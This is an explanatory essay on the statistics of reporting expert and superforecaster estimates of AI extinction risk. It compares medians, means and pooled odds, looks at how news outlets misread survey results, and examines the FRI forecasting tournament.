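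The median has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't show how far the other answers lie from it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. Their median was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' median in December 2024. The middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, but a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the percentiles that the commentator Richard Hanania quotes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A report that gave only the two medians would suggest that the models and the researchers held the same views.

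Medians also need not add up to 100%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey that asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80%, which can happen because the person with the median answer for one outcome is usually not the person with the median answer for another. The survey therefore does not support reporting an 85% chance of a neutral or good future, the figure left after subtracting the two bad medians from 100%. If every respondent's answers add up to 100%, the five means do too.

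### How headlines misread the median

Scientific American observed that the headlines about the 2023 results, released in January 2024, were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical. It presents the median of a very wide range of answers as a view the researchers shared, and it leaves out severe disempowerment, which the question included. The article then describes the event as AI that will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the 5% came from a question that didn't mention loss of control. The version that did had a median of 10%.

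IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction" for both the general question and the version limited to the next 100 years, but the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. It seems to have confused the mean with the median. A reader who used 5% to calculate an expected loss would get about a third of the right answer.

The technology news site Decrypt made a worse mistake and reported the median probability of 5% as 5% of researchers. In the survey, 5% is the probability of an event, and half of the sample gave that probability or a higher one. Decrypt's version leaves out the probability the researchers gave, so most readers will probably assume that 5% of researchers expect extinction. If a hundred researchers all said there was a 5% chance of extinction, the median would be 5%, but none of them would expect extinction.

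In the real survey, the misreading makes researchers look much less worried than they were. It suggests that 95% of them dismissed the danger, when more than 40% put it at one in ten or higher. About 5% of the researchers did give 70% or more, since the middle 90% of the answers ended at 70%. But that 5% comes from the top end of the range, and its match with the median is a coincidence.

Grace and colleagues avoid the confusion by writing that a majority of participants gave at least a 5% chance, and TIME (2024) also wrote about what a majority of respondents thought. This wording separates the share of people from the probability they gave. AI Impacts' own summary of the results gives the median and adds that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more, which shows that many researchers were well above the median.

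### Choosing the threshold

A share is easier to understand than a median, but it depends on where someone draws the line. For the 2023 question that had researchers divide 100% among possible outcomes, Grace and colleagues report these shares for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction:

| Probability given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| At least 5% | 57.8% |
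| At least 10% | 38% |
| At least 25% | about 10% |

A writer could truthfully report that most researchers, over a third of them or one in ten see a serious risk, depending on the threshold for "serious". Ten percent is popular because it is a round number that sounds alarming, but there is no basis for it in the data. It is best to report two or three thresholds, as this table does. If there is room for only one, the writer should choose it before looking at the results or use the one from earlier reports of the same survey.

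The choice between "at least" and "more than" also matters. About a fifth of these researchers gave an answer from 5% up to but not including 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. "Most researchers gave at least 5%" is therefore true, but "most researchers gave more than 5%" is almost certainly false. Grace and colleagues make a similar mistake. They write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but the chart they refer to counts everyone who answered 10% or higher. The chart's description must be the correct one at least for the version of the question that mentioned loss of control, because the median answer to that version was exactly 10%, so no more than half of its respondents can have answered above 10%. IFLScience quoted the incorrect sentence.

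Two shares from one survey can also seem to describe opposing camps when many people belong to both. On the same question, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which would support the headline "Most AI researchers are optimistic". But 48.4% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents (68.3% × 48.4%) were in both groups. The two views are compatible, since someone can believe there is a 70% chance of a better world and a 10% chance of extinction.

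Shares from different questions are not comparable, even within one series of surveys. Portfolio reports that 26% of researchers gave at least 25% in December 2024, while the share in the table above is about 10%. The 26% comes from the questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, and the 10% comes from the question about dividing 100%. The former already drew higher answers in 2023, so the two figures don't show that the number of very worried researchers more than doubled in a year.

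### When a median doubles

The median on the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubled median doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. The two measures differ mostly because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

Few people would say 7% or 13% for an event like this, so answers cluster at rounder figures such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. AI Impacts found one such cluster while checking whether people who quit the survey early could have distorted the results. Suppose that everyone who quit early, and everyone who stayed but skipped the extinction question, was less worried than the people who answered it. The true median would then lie at the current 45th percentile, where the answer was still 5%. At least one in twenty of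 those who answered therefore gave exactly 5%, and the median stays at 5% as long as its position falls within that group.

The median can therefore stay on one round number for years. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys the mean answer to that question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Anyone who followed only the median would have concluded that nothing had happened. (AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of this on opinion.)

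When the middle of the group reaches the edge of a pile, the median jumps to the next round number. Here are a hundred imaginary researchers, three of whom change their answer from 5% to 10%:

| Answer | Researchers before | Researchers after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 23 |
| 20% | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 14 | 14 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **13.2%** | **13.35%** |
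| **Share at 10% or more** | **48%** | **51%** |

The median doubles although 97 people have not changed their minds. The mean rises by 0.15 percentage points, and the share of people who give a probability of 10% or more rises by three percentage points.

Something similar probably happened in the real surveys. On the general question in 2023, at least 41% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, but fewer than half did, since the median was 5%. A rise of no more than nine points in that share was therefore enough to double the median. With the three versions combined, the share in December 2024 was only 51%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for 1,489 people. Another sample of the same size from the same population could easily have given 49%, and the combined median would then have been below 10%, quite possibly still 5%.

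The mean is a better guide to the size of the change. The combined mean of the three 2023 versions, weighted by the number of people who answered each, was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% in December 2024. The rise of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error, assuming that the later answers were as scattered as the earlier ones and that AI Impacts divided the versions among respondents in similar proportions. This is reasonable evidence of a small increase in worry. "Researchers' median estimate doubled" is true, but readers will take it to mean a much larger increase. A more accurate summary is that the average estimate rose slightly and that about half of researchers now give at least 10%.

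### Three ways to combine answers

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. An analyst might do this to compare AI with other risks, or to put a single figure into a calculation. The simplest rule is to take the median. Another is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, where *n* people give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

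A third rule is the geometric mean of odds. We first turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). Then we multiply all the odds together and take the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Finally, we divide the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds to turn them back into a probability. Pooling this way is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so it treats equal ratios of odds as equal distances.

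The odds for the five experts who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90% multiply to about 0.0000012, and the fifth root of their product is 0.065. Dividing 0.065 by 1.065 gives a pooled probability of 6.1%, close to the experts' median of 5% and far below their mean of 23.2%.

The rules react very differently when one expert changes her answer:

| Five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
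|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| **0.0001%**, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| **0%**, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, **99%** | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, **99.999999%** | 5% | 25.2% | 63% |

In the second row, the most sceptical expert lowers her answer from one in a thousand to one in a million. The median and the mean hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds falls to a quarter of what it was. In the third row, she answers exactly zero. The median and the mean again hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds becomes zero whatever the other four experts say, because it is calculated by multiplying all five experts' odds together.

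An answer of 100% has the same effect in the other direction, and an answer very close to 100% has almost as large an effect. The last two rows use the lowest and highest published figures for Roman Yampolskiy's estimate, 99% and 99.999999%. Nobody could say what experience would distinguish those two beliefs, but if he were one of the five, using the higher figure instead of the lower would raise the pooled result from 9.6% to 63%.

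### The case for the mean

Suppose a reader is sure that one of the five experts has the right probability but has no idea which. She gives each a one-in-five chance of being right, so her own probability must be a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 1%, and so on, which is the mean, 23.2%. To settle on 5%, she would have to treat the expert who said 90% as less likely to be right than the others, and she has no reason to.

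Another argument for the mean comes from its use in decisions. An expert's expected loss from a disaster is the disaster's cost multiplied by her probability, so the average of the five expected losses is the cost multiplied by the mean. A government that used the median of 5% would plan for less than a quarter of that loss. It would also make the same plan if the two most worried experts said 6% and 7% instead of 20% and 90%, which is hard to defend when the cost is so large.

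The AI Impacts surveys already use averaging to report dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers about when machines would outperform humans at every task, then took the mean of the curves, which gave the well-known forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Articles that print this date beside a 5% risk of extinction combine a date based on a mean with a median risk, usually without explanation.

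The mean's main weakness is that it assumes every answer deserves equal credence. Some respondents have thought about the question for years and others for ten seconds, and a few may have misread it. If 2% of the researchers in a survey meant to answer 5% but typed the chance that humanity survives, 95%, the mean would rise by 1.8 percentage points. That is more than the combined mean rose between 2023 and December 2024. In a small panel, the mean can depend almost entirely on one person, here the expert who said 90%. Before acting on that mean, a government should find out why she believes that, because most of the expected loss disappears if she is wrong.

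One reader of Hanania's article thinks such differences hardly matter for policy, because a 2% chance of human extinction and a 17% chance both call for cutting the risk by several orders of magnitude. This is a fair point about whether to act at all, but it is less convincing when a government has to decide how much to spend or which risk to deal with first, since the expected loss is more than eight times as large at 17% as at 2%.

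### The case for the median

The median is hard to distort. Joke answers, typing errors and deliberate exaggeration affect it only by moving people from one side of the middle to the other, so 2% of respondents cannot shift it far unless it is at the edge of a cluster of round answers. Someone would have to corrupt about half the sample to move it to an absurd value. This is a large advantage in an online survey with thousands of respondents, where nobody can check how carefully each person thought. The median is also easy to explain, and it describes an answer that a real person could have given, whereas hardly anyone in the 2023 survey can have written the mean of 16.2%.

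The median's robustness to careless extreme answers also makes it insensitive to careful ones. If the experts who said 20% and 90% studied the problem for another year and both changed their answers to 99%, the median would still be 5%. For most questions, people with extreme views are more likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to limit their influence. But with a possible catastrophe, a reader may mainly want to know whether some well-informed people have good reasons to be very worried, and the median doesn't show that. It can also fall between two camps and match almost nobody's view.

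### The case for pooling odds

The mean barely changes if an expert says 1% instead of 0.1%. Pooling odds gives a move from 0.1% to 1% about as much weight as a move from 90% to 99%.

For the five experts, the geometric mean of the odds gives a 6.1% chance of disaster and a 93.9% chance of no disaster, whichever we calculate first. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves may seem simpler, but the two results don't add up to 100%. This method gives a 3.9% chance of disaster, and applying it to the experts' probabilities of no disaster (99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 10%) gives 59.6%, for a total of 63.5%.

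The best argument for pooling odds is that the result is the same whether we update on new evidence before or after pooling. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and some regard it as a basic requirement for a pooling rule. Suppose all five experts see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, each of them should double her odds. Pooling the odds gives 11.6% whether the doubling comes before or after. The mean lacks this property. If the experts update first, the new mean is 28.0%, but doubling the odds of the old mean, 23.2%, gives 37.7%.

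Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that the experts no longer deserve equal credence once the evidence arrives. The evidence was more likely if a catastrophe was coming, so the pessimists had given it a higher probability than the sceptics had, and their forecasts have gained some support. If we adjust the weights to reflect this and then average the updated forecasts, the result is 37.7%, the same as updating the old mean. The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds therefore depends on what the pooled number represents. The mean is consistent for one reader's belief about which expert is right, provided the weights change with the evidence, while the geometric mean of odds is consistent for a compromise in which every expert keeps a fixed share of the influence.

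The practical objection to pooling odds is that it gives the most influence to the most confident experts. An expert who writes 0.0001% instead of 0.1% may have better reasons, or may just tend to give small numbers. In a forecasting tournament, where a few dozen people explain and revise their answers, the organisers can ask which it is. That isn't possible in a large survey, and answers rounded to whole percentages are too imprecise for pooling odds.

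The rule can't be used on the AI Impacts data without first replacing the answers of zero. The 5th percentile of the 2023 answers was 0%, so at least about 66 of the 1,321 researchers entered zero or a number that rounds to it. A single true zero would make the pooled risk zero, and if anyone else entered 100%, the pooled risk would be undefined. Analysts usually replace each zero with a small number such as 0.1% or 0.01%. If a share *z* of the answers are zeros, choosing a replacement ten times smaller multiplies the pooled odds by about 10^(−*z*). With 5% zeros, this lowers the odds by 11%, which may be tolerable. In a panel of five with one zero, it lowers them by 37%. An analyst who pools odds should therefore report how many answers she replaced and with what, and show the result for at least two replacement values.

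## When one figure hides two camps

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Five say 1% and five say 20%. Their median and mean are both 10.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.8%. None of the ten gave either figure. If a government adopted 10.5% as the opinion of its experts, half of them would think the figure was about ten times too high, and the other half would think it was about half what it should be.

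Statisticians call answers like these bimodal, meaning that they gather around two values with few in between. An average doesn't show this. Ten other experts who answered 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 20% would have the same median, mean, lowest answer and highest answer as the divided group. Their interquartile range would differ, at about 5.5% to 15.5% instead of 1% to 20%. But a reader who saw "1% to 20%" would probably picture answers scattered across that range, even though the divided group's answers all lie at its two ends.

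If an eleventh expert joins the divided group and also says 1%, the sixth answer becomes the middle one, so the median drops to 1%. If she says 20% instead, the median becomes 20%, while the mean rises only from 9.6% to 11.4%.

### Checking for a second peak

The simplest check is to plot every answer as a separate dot. With hundreds of answers the dots overlap, so analysts usually draw a histogram, which divides the axis into bins and shows how many answers fall into each. The number of peaks can then depend on the width of the bins. Take again the hundred imaginary researchers whose median rose to 10%, of whom 30 now answer 1%, 19 answer 5%, 23 answer 10%, 14 answer 20% and 14 answer 50%:

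| Width of each bin | Answers per bin, starting at 0% | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30, 19, 23, 0, 14, five empty bins, 14 | 4 |
| 10 points | 49, 23, 14, 0, 0, 14 | 2 |
| 20 points | 72, 14, 14 | 1 |
| 25 points | 86, 0, 14 | 2 |

A second peak in a histogram deserves attention only if it still appears with several bin widths and starting points. Most of the peaks in these estimates arise because people prefer round numbers.

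A cumulative chart avoids bins. For each probability, it shows the share of experts who gave that answer or a lower one. The line climbs steeply where many experts gave similar answers and stays flat where none answered, so two camps appear as two steep climbs with a flat stretch between them. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, plots the forecasts this way.

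Hartigan's dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, measures how far the cumulative chart is from the shape it would have with a single peak. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative line gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The "dip" is the largest vertical gap between the data's line and the closest line of this shape. The five experts at 1% and five at 20% have a dip of 0.25, the highest possible value. To see whether chance could explain a dip, the analyst calculates the dips of many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely. If fewer than 5% of these samples have a dip at least as large as the real one, she rejects a single peak.

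Round answers can also distort the result of this test. The line it fits can jump at only one value, so for the hundred researchers it can match the 30 answers of exactly 1% or the 23 of exactly 10%, but not both. At best it misses the smaller jump, 0.23, by half, so the dip is at least 0.115. With a hundred answers, the test rejects a single peak at a dip of about 0.05, so it would reject one here even if the researchers' underlying views formed a smooth curve with one peak. The analyst can allow for this by drawing her random samples from a single-peaked distribution and rounding them the way respondents do.

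Another approach is to compare how well two models fit the answers. A one-group model fits a single normal distribution, or bell curve, using a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean). A two-group model mixes two bell curves and needs five numbers: two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in one group. The extra numbers always let it fit at least as well, so a slightly better fit is not enough reason to prefer it. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, favors the two-group model only if the observed answers are more than *n*^1.5 times as likely under it as under the one-group model, where *n* is the number of answers. That is 1,000 times for 100 answers and about 156 times for 29.

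A two-group model can fit the answers better than a one-group model even if there aren't two camps. If most answers are low and a few trail off towards 100%, two bell curves will often fit this lopsided shape better than one. Two groups can also blend into one peak. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations. If the means are −*d* and +*d* and the standard deviation is σ, the curvature of the combined curve at the midpoint has the same sign as *d*²/σ² − 1. The midpoint is a valley only when this is positive, so *d* must exceed σ and the distance between the means, 2*d*, must exceed 2σ. If one group is larger than the other, the means have to be further apart still.

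A chart can have a single peak even when it combines two distinct groups. For example, men are about 13 centimetres taller than women on average, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 7 centimetres. Because the difference is just under two standard deviations, a chart of heights in a mixed crowd has one broad peak.

### How the axis changes the picture

Since estimates of AI risk can differ by many orders of magnitude, analysts often plot them on a logarithmic axis. This changes more than the spacing. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of the probabilities, meaning the share of answers per unit of the ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis the position of an answer is *y* = log₁₀(*p*). A small step d*y* on that axis covers a step of *p* × ln 10 × d*y* on the ordinary one, and both steps contain the same people, so the density on the logarithmic axis is

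*g*(*y*) = *f*(*p*) × *p* × ln 10

The factor *p* raises the curve at high probabilities compared with low ones, and this can remove a peak or create one. In the following example, the figures in the last column leave out ln 10, which is the same for every row:

| Probability | Share of answers per percentage point | Multiplied by the probability in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 4% | 4 | 16 |
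| 8% | 5 | 40 |
| 20% | 1 | 20 |

The density has two peaks on the ordinary axis, where it falls from 1% to 4%, rises again at 8% and then falls, but only one on the logarithmic axis, where it rises steadily to 8% and then falls.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of a large group gives answers centred on 0.05% and the other half gives answers centred on 5%. Each half forms a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The centres are four standard deviations apart, so that axis shows two clear peaks of equal height. To convert to the ordinary axis, we divide the curve's height by the probability *p*, which makes it a hundred times lower at 5% than at 0.05%. The upper peak disappears, and the curve falls steadily from a point just above zero.

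The best axis depends on what the reader wants to know. An ordinary axis suits a reader who cares about expected losses, because equal distances on it represent equal changes in expected loss. A logarithmic axis suits a reader who wants to know whether experts put the risk at one in a hundred or one in a million. Anyone who reports two peaks should state which axis they used. If nobody answered between 1% and 20%, that gap exists on any axis, so it is better evidence of two camps than the shape of a curve.

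The 2023 AI Impacts survey has no such empty stretch. From the shares of researchers who gave at least 5%, 10% and 25% to an extremely bad outcome, which Grace and colleagues report, we can calculate the density in four ranges on both axes:

| Answer | Share of researchers | Per percentage point | Per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42.2% | 8.4 | No lower limit |
| 5% to just under 10% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 66 |
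| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% | 1.9 | 70 |
| 25% and above | about 10% | 0.13 | 17 |

On the ordinary axis, the density falls from each range to the next. On the logarithmic axis, it is almost level between 5% and 25% and much lower above that. Neither column shows a separate group of pessimists. We could miss a narrow second peak with four such wide ranges, but nearly half of these researchers answered between 5% and 25%, where we would expect few people if there were two opposing camps.

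Optimists and worried researchers also overlap, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. A separate question asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues summarise its 1,321 answers with a mean, standard deviation, median and interquartile range, none of which can show whether the answers have a second peak. The data are public, so anyone can check for one.

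### Where to put the zeros

A logarithmic axis cannot show answers of exactly 0%, and how chart makers handle those answers affects how divided the experts look.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* covers 163 forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100, but leaves the seven zeros, six of them from superforecasters, out of its averages and percentiles. It calls a forecast of zero unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident, but supposes that these people meant an astronomically low risk. If so, leaving them out removes some of the firmest sceptics and makes the group look more worried than it was.

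A 2026 reanalysis of the tournament instead plotted each zero as one in a quadrillion, four orders of magnitude below the lowest positive forecast. This keeps the sceptics on the chart, but their distance from everyone else is arbitrary. Had the zeros been plotted as one in a trillion, the gap would have been one order of magnitude instead of four. A reader could easily mistake the column of zeros for a separate camp.

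*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* places every answer of 0.1% or less, including zero, at the bottom of its axis. This avoids a false gap, but it puts answers of one in a thousand, one in a billion and never at the same point, which can look like agreement.

The clearest solution is to put the zeros in their own column, beyond a break in the axis, and label it "0%" with the number of people. The break shows readers that the distance between the zeros and the other answers isn't to scale. The analyst should also run the dip test or the model comparison both with and without the zeros. If the evidence for two peaks depends on where she put the zeros, she has no evidence of two peaks among the other answers.

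### Individual answers in the tournament

The 2026 reanalysis plots the individual forecasts from FRI's tournament on a logarithmic axis. Its author says they are generally sceptical about existential risk, has done paid consulting for FRI, and calls the analysis crude. The distributions come straight from FRI's public data, so the author's opinions matter more for the interpretation than for the ranges.

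On an ordinary axis, the 88 superforecasters seem largely to agree about AI extinction by 2100, because about half of their answers cluster next to zero. A logarithmic axis spreads these answers out. The highest answer overall is 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the superforecasters thought extinction was unlikely, but they differed greatly on how unlikely it was.

The 29 AI experts gave higher answers with less scatter. Two answers were orders of magnitude below the rest, and the others were spread roughly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty, so they did not form two camps. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in general existential risk were the group that agreed most about 2100, with answers within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, but they too were deeply divided about the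 near term.

These groups are too small for the exact shape of a histogram to mean much. Suppose 27 experts really are spread evenly across three orders of magnitude, and we sort them into six equal bins. Each bin will hold four or five people on average, but chance will make some fuller than others. Six columns of different heights can be arranged in 720 orders, and only 32 of those have a single peak. Leaving ties aside, an evenly spread group would therefore show two or more peaks about 19 times in 20, and a reader looking for camps could mistake those peaks for them.

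Pooling all the forecasters gives a larger sample, but the range still looks wide. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts each forecast into a yearly risk. If we convert these back to risks by 2100, the middle 90% of the 156 AI forecasts above zero run from about one in a million to 37%. In yearly terms, the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th, compared with about 5,800 times for extinction through nuclear war, so the forecasters disagreed much more about AI. The choice of average mattered far less, since the highest of the median, mean, geometric mean and pooled odds for AI was about 22 times the lowest.

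### Tool and agent

Field reports that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints. The 111 experts who responded, about 10% of those he had emailed, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. He calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

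These are clusters of statements, and they don't show that the people form clusters. Field linked two statements if the correlation between them was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show two camps. Height and shoe size are closely related among men, for example, but men don't divide into a large group and a small group.

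The same is true of beliefs about AI. If experts' levels of worry form a single bell curve, and each answer reflects the expert's worry plus some random variation, the more worried experts will tend to agree with the agent statements and reject the tool statements. This could produce all the correlations Field found, even with most of the experts near the middle and no gap anywhere. To look for camps, he could give each person a total score across the statements and plot the 111 scores.

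His published figures show little sign of a sharp division. The standard deviation would be 2 if half of the experts had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and about 1.41 if they had spread evenly over the five options. The largest standard deviation for any of the nine statements was 1.32, which rules out two equal camps at the extremes. Milder camps at 2 and 4 are still possible, since their standard deviation would be 1. At least 20% of the experts must also have held beliefs from both clusters, because 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

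The clearest contrast was between occupations. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. But only about ten people, or 9% of the sample, worked in safety, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the survey. He suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. That fits his explanation, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

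Even if the experts did fall into two groups on these statements, their probability estimates might not. Someone who sees AI as a tool could put the risk of catastrophe at 5% because she expects terrorists to use it, and someone who expects AI to develop its own drives could also say 5% because he trusts engineers to contain them. Field's results concern agreement with statements and include no probabilities, so they can't show that experts' estimates of the risk have two peaks.

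### Groups that the researchers recruited

The tournament had two sides because FRI invited both subject experts and superforecasters (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This is good evidence of a lasting difference between the groups, but it doesn't show whether experts in general would split into two camps if nobody had sorted them first.

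The difference between AI experts and superforecasters might not produce two peaks even within the tournament. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' median, or 0.9 orders of magnitude higher. Two equal bell curves that far apart have separate peaks on a logarithmic axis only if each has a standard deviation below 0.45 orders of magnitude. An even spread from 0.1% to 100%, which roughly describes most of the AI experts' answers, has a standard deviation of about 0.87, and the superforecasters' answers covered a much wider range. This is only a rough guide, because the real groups were unequal in size and not bell-shaped, but a combined chart would probably show one broad spread with the experts towards the top. It would therefore be accurate to report that experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters, but not that forecasters fell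 into two camps.

A later FRI project recruited some participants because they were sceptical of AI risk and others because they were concerned about it, so a gap between its two groups was part of the design. Such a project can help explain why people disagree, but it can't show how many people hold each view or fall in between.

In the 2021 poll of safety researchers, the five respondents from MIRI gave a far higher mean than the others who named an employer. They had not been recruited as a camp, so this result comes closer to evidence that one exists. Still, five people from one organisation are a small basis for dividing a field, and the two means don't show whether individual answers overlapped.

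A real second peak can also come from an assumption that the question leaves open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a standing panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The post gives no individual answers, so it can't show whether the panel was divided, but both medians come from the same group of experts. If a survey didn't specify the scenario, some respondents might assume slow progress and answer 2%, while others assumed rapid progress and answered 10%. Their answers would have two peaks even if everyone agreed about the risk in each scenario. Asking for the risk in each scenario and the probability of rapid progress would show whether respondents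 disagree about the danger of AI or about how fast it will advance.

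## Why superforecasters and domain experts differ, and how to report the gap

AI specialists put the risk of extinction several times higher than people with a record of accurate forecasts do, and months of paid discussion barely changed either group's estimates. FRI has been trying since 2022 to find out why they disagree. A reporter who has both figures needs to decide how to present the difference and whether there is reason to trust one group more.

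### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with FRI, swaps the two numbers.) Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run dangers in general.

To recruit experts, FRI contacted research organisations, university departments and company labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. FRI offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Hundreds of people applied, and FRI picked those with the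 most expertise. The experts were therefore people who knew the subject and were willing to spend much of a summer on the tournament.

All participants answered the same questions. Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that his team had spent about six months on the definitions. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

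The participants first made their forecasts alone, as Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. After that, FRI merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Teams wrote up the main arguments they had heard, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had a financial reason to persuade the other side.

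Rewarding accurate forecasts is harder when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock and two co-authors had proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. For example, she might believe that the risk is 10% but expect a typical superforecaster to say 0.5% and a typical expert 4%. FRI could check the last two numbers as soon as the tournament ended, and it rewarded the people whose predictions came closest. The method encourages participants to listen to each other, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If the whole group were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the person who best predicted the group's forecasts would still get the top score.

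According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind this design was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring predictive skill, and the two groups would converge on good estimates. The groups did not converge on most of the risks.

### How large the gap is

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, as Hadshar and FRI report them.

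| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |

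Secondhand figures for the tournament are often wrong. Even Karger, speaking from memory, told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 1%. Those figures are for extinction from any cause, and the 6% comes from all the experts, not only those in AI.

For later dates, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts shrinks and the difference in percentage points grows. For 2030, a journalist could accurately write either that experts thought AI extinction 200 times as likely as superforecasters did, or that the two groups were within 0.02 percentage points of each other. For 2100, she could also write that experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI and superforecasters gave it a 99.6% chance, which makes the two groups appear to agree.

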